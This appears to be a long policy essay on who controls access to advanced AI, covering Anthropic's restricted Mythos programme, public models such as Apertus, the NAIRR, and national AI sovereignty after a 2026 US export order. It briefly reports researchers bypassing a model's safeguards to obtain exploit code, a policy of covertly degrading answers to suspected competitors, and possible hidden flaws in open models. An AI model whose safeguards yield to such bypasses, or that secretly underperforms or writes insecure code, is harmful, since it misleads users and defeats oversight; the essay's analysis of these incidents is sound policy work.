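European banks were among the first to complain about access to Anthropic's Mythos. The Star's *Mythos access must be granted on level playing field, Nagel says* (2026) reports that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, accepted that the world must prevent misuse but said all relevant institutions should have access, to avoid "competitive distortions". The Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, wanted European governments to press Anthropic or the Trump administration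 for access. it-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that only a handful of American banks had access at the time.

The excluded banks still got some benefit, because maintainers repaired the flaws that Anthropic described in FFmpeg, Linux and OpenBSD, and those repairs protect everyone who installs them. But nobody was using Mythos to check the software that a German bank had written for itself, while an American competitor could use it to check its own.

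Members faced restrictions too, under confidentiality agreements that Anthropic said partners had initially requested. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that Anthropic later changed the rules to let members share findings with other companies, regulators and the public. Soon after the change, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote in a letter that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent dangers.

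Members could not count on keeping their access to Mythos either, because Anthropic and the US government controlled it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was reportedly among the organisations that joined in June (Analytics Insight, *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*). Within weeks, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA lost the model, while the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept the preview version.

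OpenAI chose a more open approach a week after Glasswing began. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who could prove their identity, and rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The contrast with Glasswing was smaller than this suggests, because OpenAI offered most of these people existing models with fewer refusals. At first it gave its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted companies, organisations and researchers.

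Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket that Glasswing could break American antitrust law. Its members included companies that compete with one another and with outsiders, and they planned to exchange security information and best practices. Google could secure its browser before rivals secured theirs, and CrowdStrike had a tool that smaller security firms lacked. Singh also finds it unclear how Anthropic decided which companies counted as critical.

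American law generally lets a supplier choose its own customers, so Anthropic's choice of members may well have been legal on its own. An antitrust case against the group would be much stronger if members had agreed among themselves whom to keep out. Singh suggests that companies in this position ask the Justice Department for a formal opinion, which could limit what members share and how long their exclusive access lasts. The department gave such opinions quickly to medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic.

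*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, by an adviser who helped to design Meta's Oversight Board, proposes making Glasswing permanent and independent of Anthropic. It says such a body would need expert assessors, broad membership, a penalty for staying out, and regulators, insurers or courts to back its judgments. It also warns that a badly designed version could become a cartel whose competitors have to beg for licences. That warning is hard to reconcile with the penalty the essay suggests, which is that the large cloud companies could refuse to carry models from developers that don't take part. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all founding partners, so a small developer that the body rejected could lose its main routes to customers.

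The restriction seems justified at first, because Anthropic had found flaws in software that almost everyone uses and expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Letting one company choose the members was harder to justify. A published standard, an independent body to hear appeals and a fixed date for review would have kept most of the protection and given a rejected bank a way to challenge the decision.

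### Chalmers's objections to community control

Some critics of the large AI companies would go beyond sharing a few systems and replace corporate AI with small models that communities own and govern. Chalmers argues in the Cosmos Institute essay that this would fail, for reasons that also apply to many of the systems described above.

One problem with community ownership is that it is often unclear which community should decide. A model that screens job applications affects applicants, employers and the workers who labelled its training data, who may live on different continents. Te Hiku avoids this problem because the iwi existed long before the model and already had ways of making decisions together. The same is true of a trade union or a farmers' cooperative, but not of everyone affected by a chatbot, so community ownership suits some systems much better than others.

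Chalmers also expects an organised or articulate minority to take over. The people who attend meetings about AI are usually activists, academics and professionals. If only 200 members of a 10,000-member cooperative vote, 101 of them can decide for everyone. A cooperative could choose its decision-makers by lot, as Seger and colleagues suggest for wider questions about AI, though some of those chosen would decline. It could also make it easy for members to leave. A publisher that disliked how a minority ran OpenMined's network could stop answering queries, but a hospital can't easily remove the influence of its data from a model it has already helped to train.

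The objection about money is harder to answer. Someone has to pay for computing, set technical standards and settle disputes between communities, and Chalmers doubts that voluntary agreements can do this. Large companies could also outcompete community projects unless governments subsidise or protect those projects. *Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem* (Taylor, Kehler and colleagues, 2025) argues that cheaper computing and software have made small local models inexpensive. Te Hiku's results support this, as does Roodman's finding that the cost of a given level of performance falls about thirteenfold a year. But the Māori text-to-speech model still has only a year of donated computing, and a group that relies on a donor or a state grant has to satisfy its funder.

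Chalmers's last objection is that choosing small models would mean giving up benefits that only large ones provide. Chalmers cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a large model that has produced a public good. This is a strong argument against replacing large models, but Taylor and colleagues want local models to complement them. The Decentralization Research Center likewise found that alternatives can work without matching the most advanced models. The delivery drivers could train their pay model on a rented machine and use a commercial chatbot for everything else. They would then control the model that affects their wages, though they would still have no control over the chatbot.

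## AI provided by public institutions

Public AI means computing, models or services that public bodies provide for general use, or that companies provide under public rules. For example, a government could train a general-purpose chatbot for everybody, which a delivery drivers' cooperative couldn't afford to do. The Swiss and American programmes are tiny compared with those of the leading companies, so the case for public AI has to hold even if public systems stay well behind the most advanced ones.

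### Four kinds of public AI

People use the term for four different activities, which have different effects on access and control.

| What the public body does | Access | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Provides computing to researchers | Researchers can run experiments they could not otherwise afford | Researchers control what they build, but the public body decides who gets computing time |
| Builds a model and publishes it | Anyone with the hardware can run it | Anyone can inspect or alter a copy, but the public body decides what goes into the next version |
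| Runs an existing open-weight model as a service | People need no hardware of their own | The public body chooses the model and holds the data, while users have only access |
| Sets conditions on what it buys | Little changes unless the conditions cover price | The buyer gains whatever rights the contract gives it, and the supplier keeps the model |

One institution can do several of these things. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) provides computing power to researchers and helped build a model called Apertus. According to CSCS (2026), it is also launching a service that runs Apertus and other models for Swiss academics.

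Running an existing model is the cheapest way to offer a public chatbot, because somebody else has already paid for the training. But the public body depends on the developer for the next version, and usually can't find out what data the model was trained on. Building its own model avoids both problems but costs much more.

Governments can use purchasing rules to influence AI systems they could never build themselves. A ministry buying a chatbot for 3,000 schools, for example, could require the supplier to let schools export their records, warn them before changing the model, and allow outside audits. Gahntz recommends using public purchasing to support alternatives to the dominant suppliers, and attaching structural conditions to public spending on AI. A ministry has more bargaining power than a single school, but not much if only one supplier meets its needs, so these rules work best when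 it has several to choose from.

### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of it in languages other than English.

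The team used only openly available data. If a website's owner had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, the team removed that site's pages even from data collected years earlier. They also used a training method that makes the model much less likely to repeat its sources word for word.

The main training run for the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). It used up to 4,096 chips at once on Alps, a CSCS supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia chips. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, began with over 10 million GPU-hours from CSCS and a grant of 20 million Swiss francs. That funding supports the whole initiative, including Apertus, and the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* dates it to 2025–2028.

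In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can also take images and audio as input. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the new version was allocated 9 million GPU-hours, including those for experiments and later stages of training. The team published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, along with the code, a list of every dataset and copies of the model saved during training. A compressed version of the larger model fits on a single chip with 96 GB of memory, so a town or hospital could run it without a data centre.

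### How well Apertus performs

Xu and colleagues compared the larger model with OLMo, whose developer also publishes its data and code, and with Google's open-weight Gemma 4. The table gives percentage scores with extended reasoning switched off.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | OLMo 3.1 (32B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
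| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 |

Apertus improved greatly in ten months, but Gemma 4 beats it on all five tests with less than half as many parameters. Gemma even answers questions about Switzerland better. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, says that fully open developers have to give up some data and that this makes their models perform worse. That can't explain the whole gap, because OLMo is also fully open and does much better than Apertus at mathematics and programming. Apertus's rule about website owners may account for some of the rest.

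Apertus 1.5 has other weaknesses that matter to a public office. On one test of short factual questions, the larger model answered falsely 60% of the time, up from 54% for its predecessor. Xu and colleagues also say they did not design its training for work as an agent.

Apertus is much stronger in Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages. Bilingual judges scored translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, without knowing which model had produced them. The smaller Apertus 1.5 scored 77 out of 100, while EuroLLM, a larger European model, scored 3.5 and Ministral 3 scored zero. The judges came from the Apertus team and its contacts, and they did not assess Gemma 4. Still, a gap this wide suggests that a public developer can serve people whom companies have little commercial reason to serve.

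### Who uses it

Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a model many times, or download it and never run it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knows of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 versions that other people have adapted.

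The canton of Ticino is moving its automatic translation of administrative documents to Apertus. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and can now translate them without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a Basel news outlet, runs the model on local hardware to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

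Other organisations have held back from using Apertus. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than the first version, but it was still worse than commercial models at keeping to the documents it was given, and Liip has not used it for clients. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that works extensively with Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The best open-weight models are about three months behind.

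Apertus also takes computing time from other public research, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about how to divide the time. Version 1.5 was allocated 9 million GPU-hours, a little under 10% of what all the chips in Alps could provide in a year. In its 2026 call for large projects, EPFL invites applicants to request more than 500,000 GPU-hours each. The Apertus 1.5 allocation could have supported 18 projects of 500,000 GPU-hours.

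### Computing for American researchers

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing, data and models and lets them decide what to build. It began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among NAIRR's private partners. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the operations centre, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner.

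The centre's budget is $35 million, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the New Jersey Institute of Technology's notice to potential applicants. Granted, a company that sells help with grant applications, says in *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) that the money covers five years and pays mostly for a portal, training and user support. Federal agencies, universities and companies supply the computing, so the budget greatly understates the value of what researchers receive.

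Granted describes an unusually quick way of allocating that computing. Applicants who submit a form and a three-page description by the 15th of the month get a decision by the end of the following month. A start-up allocation lasts about three months and lets a team test whether its idea works, while a full project lasts about a year. Academics, non-profits, public agencies and small companies with federal grants can apply, as can graduate students with a supporting letter. Recipients must publish their results.

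CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reported that NAIRR had supported more than 400 research teams when NSF was first seeking an operator, and Granted now puts the number at about 900 teams and educators. These figures don't show how many applicants NAIRR turned away or how much computing the successful ones wanted, so they are better evidence of what NAIRR could supply than of what researchers need.

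Granted gives NAIRR's total capacity as about 3.77 exaFLOPS, a measure of arithmetic speed. An Nvidia H100 chip runs at just under a thousandth of an exaFLOPS at the precision common in AI training. If the NAIRR figure uses the same precision, the programme has the equivalent of about 3,800 H100s. If 900 teams shared that capacity equally at once, each would have about four chips. Selected teams can get much more through a partnership that offers thousands of newer chips.

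Frontier developers work on a much larger scale. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in December 2025. On that basis, NAIRR has about 0.2% as much computing as OpenAI, and Alps about 0.6%. OpenAI's chips could supply Apertus 1.5's 9 million GPU-hours in a little over five hours. In about eight hours, Anthropic spends as much on computing and infrastructure as the operations centre's whole five-year budget.

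### The case for a public option

A public option is a service that a public body offers alongside private ones, as a public library exists alongside bookshops. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have called for a public option in AI. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, they welcome the American debate about data centres but worry that it obscures a larger problem, the concentrated power of AI companies and their political and financial influence.

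One argument for a public option is that it gives everyone a minimum level of access. People could still use it if a company raised its price or closed their account. The public service might be less capable, but translating a tax form or explaining it plainly doesn't require a frontier model. A public model also helps buyers judge private offers. A city that knows what it costs to run Apertus can tell whether a supplier's price is reasonable, and can ask why the supplier won't list its training data when Apertus's developers have.

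The argument for public AI with the best evidence so far is that it enables independent research. Because the Apertus team published copies of the model from many stages of training, researchers can study when a fault first appeared as well as whether the finished model has it. One group found signals inside the smaller model that reveal when it is about to start repeating itself. Researchers with access only to a chatbot can't do this kind of work. AI Singapore chose Apertus partly because it needed to know exactly what data the model was trained on.

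Independent research also requires funding for researchers. Granted notes that NSF planned 1,500 new graduate fellowships for 2027, down from nearly 2,600, while it was expanding access to computing. The added computing will do little for independent research if fewer people can afford to stay at universities and use it.

### Konwinski's research commons

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons much larger than Apertus or NAIRR. Scientists from many institutions could work at the frontier there without joining a private laboratory. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it, and it would offer frontier-scale computing, the best models and permanent support staff.

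Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or attack computer systems, but he objects to letting a few companies decide who may study the technology. His example is a policy that let Anthropic worsen its model's answers, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski's objection was that the company thought it had the right to make that decision. He also argues that safety depends on finding mistakes, and that more researchers would find more of them.

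Konwinski's precedent is the internet, which grew from a research network because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee made its basic protocols open to everyone. The comparison supports open standards better than it supports a commons with its own frontier models, because sharing a protocol costs almost nothing, while Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions.

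Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but he hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas the companies have overlooked. That is plausible for methods of testing and aligning models, which researchers can often develop on smaller systems, but less plausible for dangers that appear only in the most capable models. A commons with a tenth of OpenAI's computing would need about 170,000 chips, nearly sixteen times as many as Alps has. Companies could let the commons' researchers study their best models, but the researchers would then need the companies' permission, which Konwinski wants to free them from.

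If the commons did reach the frontier, it too would hold dangerous capabilities. Its managers would have to decide who could use its models and whether to publish the weights. They might make those decisions more openly than a company would, but they would still control access.

### Can a weaker public model restrain private suppliers?

A public model can limit prices even if it is worse than the private one, provided it is good enough for the job. A customer will pay extra only for the difference in quality, so

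highest private price = public price + (value of private model − value of public model)

Suppose a translation office values a private model at $100 a month per employee and a public one at $70, and the public one costs $10. The private supplier can charge at most $40, because above that the office would do better with the public model. Without a public model, the supplier could charge up to $100. It could still charge $100 for a job that the public model can't do, such as running a complex agent.

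Ticino's decision shows that some customers will switch, although it doesn't show that any supplier cut its price in response. The pressure on suppliers quickly disappears when the public model falls short on the quality a customer cares about most, as Liip's decision shows.

A harder objection is that open-weight models from companies already provide most of this competition. If one of these models were worth $90 a month to the office and cost $10 a month to run, the private supplier could charge only $20, with or without the public model. A government that mainly wanted lower prices would therefore do better to run the best available open-weight model as a public service than to train its own.

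The case for training a public model rests on other benefits. Apertus serves Romansh speakers and suits buyers who must know where its training data came from. Training it also maintains the skills needed to build a model, and those skills would become much more valuable if companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models.

### Where the money goes

Public AI sends money to the companies that already dominate the AI stack. Alps runs on Nvidia chips and a Hewlett Packard Enterprise network, and the Apertus team adapted Nvidia's software to train its model. In the United States, some of NAIRR's computing comes from companies that sell AI, and students who learn on a company's tools may later buy them.

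But a public body that owns its machines has more control than one that rents them. CSCS decides who uses Alps, and no cloud company can raise its rent or end its contract. Ticino can likewise run Apertus without asking the developers' permission. Public owners depend on suppliers again when their machines need replacing, and NAIRR is more exposed because a partner can choose not to renew its contribution.

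The sums are also too small to matter much to the suppliers. All the chips in Alps amount to less than 0.1% of the world's AI computing power, so Switzerland's purchase hardly strengthened Nvidia, and Switzerland can't demand much in return. Several governments buying together could insist on conditions, such as software that also works on other companies' chips. Without such conditions, public spending can spread control of models while leaving the supply of chips as concentrated as before.

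### Political control

A government that pays for a model may want to influence its answers. The Apertus team wrote a charter of eleven principles for the model's behaviour, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. It then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and 97% of non-neutral responses supported the principles. This is reassuring, but the survey was an easy test, since few people would oppose clear writing or preventing harm. The researchers had also written the principles before they asked anyone. For the first version, they used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to grade answers on controversial topics against the charter.

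Publishing the charter, the data and the training methods makes political interference easier to detect. If a future government ordered the team to make Apertus praise its policies, outsiders could compare the new version with the old one. Xu and colleagues point out that anyone who disagrees with a principle can see what to change and then retrain the model. Being able to retrain it protects a newspaper that runs its own copy better than it protects a pupil who uses the version their school provides.

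Openness doesn't protect NAIRR's budget. GovExec reports that NSF began mass terminations of grants in April 2025, after the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Some of the terminated grants funded work on AI, including deepfake detection. NSF also funds NAIRR's operations centre. NAIRR posts a summary of each project online with the researcher's name, which helps the public see who gets computing but would also help an official find projects to cancel.

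Multi-year funding, published criteria and an appeals body outside the ministry would make interference harder. NAIRR's five-year agreement and its many suppliers help somewhat, but a determined government could still end the agreement or decline to renew it.

Private ownership does not reliably protect AI users from governments either. An American order cut off the EU cybersecurity agency's access to Mythos. No government could withdraw Apertus from Ticino in that way, because Ticino runs the model on its own servers, but Ticino would still need someone to pay for the next version.

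## AI controlled by states and regions

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models everywhere, three days after releasing them. Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1. Governments allied to the United States learned from this that Washington could cut off their hospitals, companies and security agencies from such models overnight. Many now want more AI sovereignty, the ability of a state or region to keep using and governing AI without permission from another state or a company.

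### What the order cut off

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to some members of Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a British hospital could keep using Claude Opus 4.8. The order therefore tested how much people depended on the newest capabilities rather than on AI as a whole.

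The government acted after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did little to keep this particular ability from foreign attackers.

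### Whether using a model is an export

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export something. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the US government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

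Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this legal basis "novel and uncertain". Giving a foreigner the model's weights would probably count as an export. But a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

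The government could argue that access amounts to an export because it lets rivals copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay replies that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners don't cover the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes recover the original code from it. A customer sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

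These legal doubts give other countries little reassurance. An American court might eventually have overturned the order, but Anthropic had to obey it immediately, and foreign ministries had no quick way to challenge it.

### How other governments responded

Britain asked the White House for an exemption from the Fable 5 ban and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but this close cooperation did not guarantee Britain access. The European Union also negotiated with the White House, because Anthropic had no power to restore the service.

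The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", The Decoder reports. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes politicians in several countries who called for more European AI. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for Europe to build its own computing capacity, conduct its own frontier research and recruit engineers from abroad.

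American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. The US government approved a group of them on June 26, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the controls ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless requests more often. It also promised the US government earlier access to powerful models, a share of its computing power for testing, and staff to help with the tests. The US government thus gained influence over Anthropic through the dispute, while other governments did not.

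The order soon affected other developers. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and in July the government approved a general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that developers can no longer treat such requests as voluntary. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for the most capable models but did not publish it. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Until the framework is public, a foreign government can't know how much notice it would get of another withdrawal.

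### Canada without American suppliers

One way to measure a country's AI sovereignty is by what it could still do if a supplier or foreign government refused to serve it. Canada, for example, has a language-model developer, Cohere, and a leading research institute, Mila, but can't make advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes a national strategy based on sovereign capacity, narrowly targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues.

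The table gives rough estimates of what Canada could replace if the United States stopped supplying it with AI chips, cloud services and models, and pressed U.S. allies to withhold chips too.

| Part | Within a month | Within five years | Not at all on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | None, but installed chips would keep working | Some older or less efficient chips from other countries | The most advanced chips |
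| Data centres | Space on Canadian-owned machines, for essential services | New sites with Canadian electricity, if it had chips to put in them | Sites filled with the newest chips |
| Models | Cohere's models and open-weight models | A good national model | A model that keeps up with the frontier |
| Staff | Enough to run existing models, from universities and companies | Enough to train new ones | Nothing essential |
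| Applications | Those that already work with several models | Most office and public-service software | Those that need frontier capabilities |

The month matters most for hospitals and government offices, and it is the easiest part to prepare for. Suppose 300,000 Canadian civil servants each use 200,000 tokens a day, for a total of 60 billion. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can hold a compressed model with a trillion parameters. At 5,000 tokens a second, it would produce 432 million a day, so Canada would need about 139 servers. Four times as many, to cover the busiest hours, would require roughly 4,400 chips, about two-fifths as many as the Swiss supercomputer Alps has. These figures are invented, and agents could use far more tokens, but a middle-sized country can clearly afford enough chips to keep basic services running.

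To control its own AI, Canada would have to own the chips or rent them from a supplier that Washington couldn't order to cut off its access. A data centre in Toronto that belongs to an American cloud company is subject to Canadian law, but the company could still lock its customers out. Canada could seize the building but might lack the passwords, software updates and spare parts to run the machines.

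Chips would become the main problem over the following years. If a server lasts six years and Canada had bought equal numbers every year, it would lose a sixth of the original stock each year and have half left after three years. The chips in the remaining servers would also fall behind those used elsewhere. Canada can build data centres and train engineers in that time, but it can't reproduce the international supply chain behind the most advanced chips.

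### How much insurance to buy

Some of the disagreement about AI sovereignty is about how much protection is worth paying for. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $10 billion and has a 10% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Keeping open-weight models ready on domestic machines would cost $300 million a year and prevent 80% of the loss, saving $800 million. A national frontier programme would cost $20 billion a year and prevent 95%, saving $950 million.

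With these invented numbers, the fallback saves more than it costs, but the frontier programme costs an extra $19.7 billion to save another $150 million. The expected loss would have to exceed $130 billion a year for the programme to be the better insurance. Its supporters therefore need other reasons, such as military strength, economic growth or the danger of a permanent cut-off.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* similarly argues that countries such as Britain and Canada should compete in putting AI to use. This argument is persuasive for translating documents or summarising case files, but weaker for cybersecurity, where a small lead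 can let an attacker find a flaw that the defender's model misses.

### Four strategies

| Strategy | What the country could keep after a refusal | What it would still need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Build a full national stack | Potentially everything | Nothing, if it succeeded |
| Run open-weight models at home | The models it has downloaded | Chips and new models |
| Pool resources with allies | Its share of joint machines and models | Its partners' cooperation, and usually chips |
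| Bargain with a scarce input | Whatever the other side can't afford to refuse | Most of the stack |

No country has a full national AI stack today. The United States depends on Taiwanese chip manufacturing and Dutch chipmaking machines. China has come closest to building without American help, but Huawei's output of AI computing power is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Even if the group succeeded, Britain would have replaced only one part of the stack, the model.

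The EU has much more money, but far less than the leading companies. On June 3, nine days before the order, the Commission proposed a package that aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software over a decade. That is about $49 billion a year, or 7% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026. The Commission has not decided where the money will come from. Nolan also reports that only around 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and that the economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble".

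Using open-weight models is the cheapest strategy and the quickest to produce results. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Latin American countries have Latam-GPT, and South-East Asia has SEA-LION. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards such models and to increase China's influence.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that adopts them trades one kind of dependence for another. China can't withdraw a model that Singapore has already downloaded, which makes this dependence much less dangerous than relying on Fable. But Chinese companies could keep their next models closed, perhaps on their government's orders. A model could also have political biases or a hidden flaw that makes it write insecure code in certain circumstances. Running the model offline would stop it from sending data abroad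 but wouldn't remove the flaw, which testers might miss.

On Raschka's December figures, a government that ruled out Chinese models would fall a further 84 days behind the best closed models. The US government may also press others to rule them out. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished framework does not restrict open models after their release, but that the US government has other tools it could use against Chinese ones. A careful government would keep tested models from several countries, so that it could switch if one developer stopped releasing weights.

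The EU's main joint project is a plan for up to seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres that companies would build and run. Public bodies would buy computing time in advance, which would guarantee investors a customer. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) puts the public funding at up to €10 billion and the expected private investment at €20 billion or more. At their third-quarter rate, the four American companies invest €30 billion in about 15 days.

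The gigafactories will also take time to open. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, originally set a November 12 deadline for bids. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says the deadline for one of the two lots has been extended to February 4, 2027, so that member states can finish their budget procedures. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says the sites are expected to start operating within 18 months of selection, which means the second half of 2028 if EuroHPC chooses the winners next spring. Most of the public money would come from the EU budget that begins in 2028.

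The chips will probably be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, CDE Almería reports. As with Alps, local ownership would protect users from being cut off by a foreign cloud company, but the US government could stop the sites from expanding or replacing their chips.

Other countries are forming smaller partnerships. Cohere made a deal with the German developer Aleph Alpha. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) presents the deal as part of a wider search for alternatives to American and Chinese technology. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, visited Berlin in November to discuss sovereignty and closer cooperation, according to *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026).

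More ambitious proposals call for middle powers to train frontier models together. An essay in the Taipei Times (2025) recommends an "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory that would train open models and give them away. The name refers to the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. Research institutes in five countries argue, in a memo published through the Paris Peace Forum, that a coordinated group can still afford frontier training but that "the window is closing". Anthropic's computing costs are quadrupling every year, so a group that spent two years negotiating would need sixteen times its original budget to match the company.

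In *The Moonshot*, Leicht favours a coalition of liberal democracies. Europe would bring money and industry, Canada and Britain would bring technical talent, Japan and South Korea would bring their place in the chip supply chain, and Australia, Canada and Norway would provide sites for data centres. Leicht warns that internal strife could wreck the coalition. The members would have to agree on where to put the computers and who could use them in an emergency. If the main site were in Norway and a war broke out, the Norwegian government might take all the computing time for itself. Sharing copies of the model weights would protect the other members' access to existing models, as long as they had chips to run them on.

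**Bargaining.** A country that controls something others need can threaten to withhold it. South Korea could apply pressure quickly by withholding memory chips, because every new AI processor needs them. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, but the pressure would build more slowly because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have. Carrying out either threat would hurt allies as well as the United States, and Washington could retaliate by withholding components, software or military help. Canada can offer electricity, but companies that have not yet invested in a Canadian site can build elsewhere.

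The Decoder reports that some European experts would rather secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey American law whatever it had promised customers. A treaty with the US government would be stronger, although a later president could still break it.

For now, many countries bargain inside Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing. Brookings counts 24 signatories and notes that the EU joined in late June, after initial French opposition. The EU joined within weeks of the order that cut Europe off. Brookings argues that middle powers fall back on such arrangements because they haven't built a framework of their own.

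### The case for several centres of power

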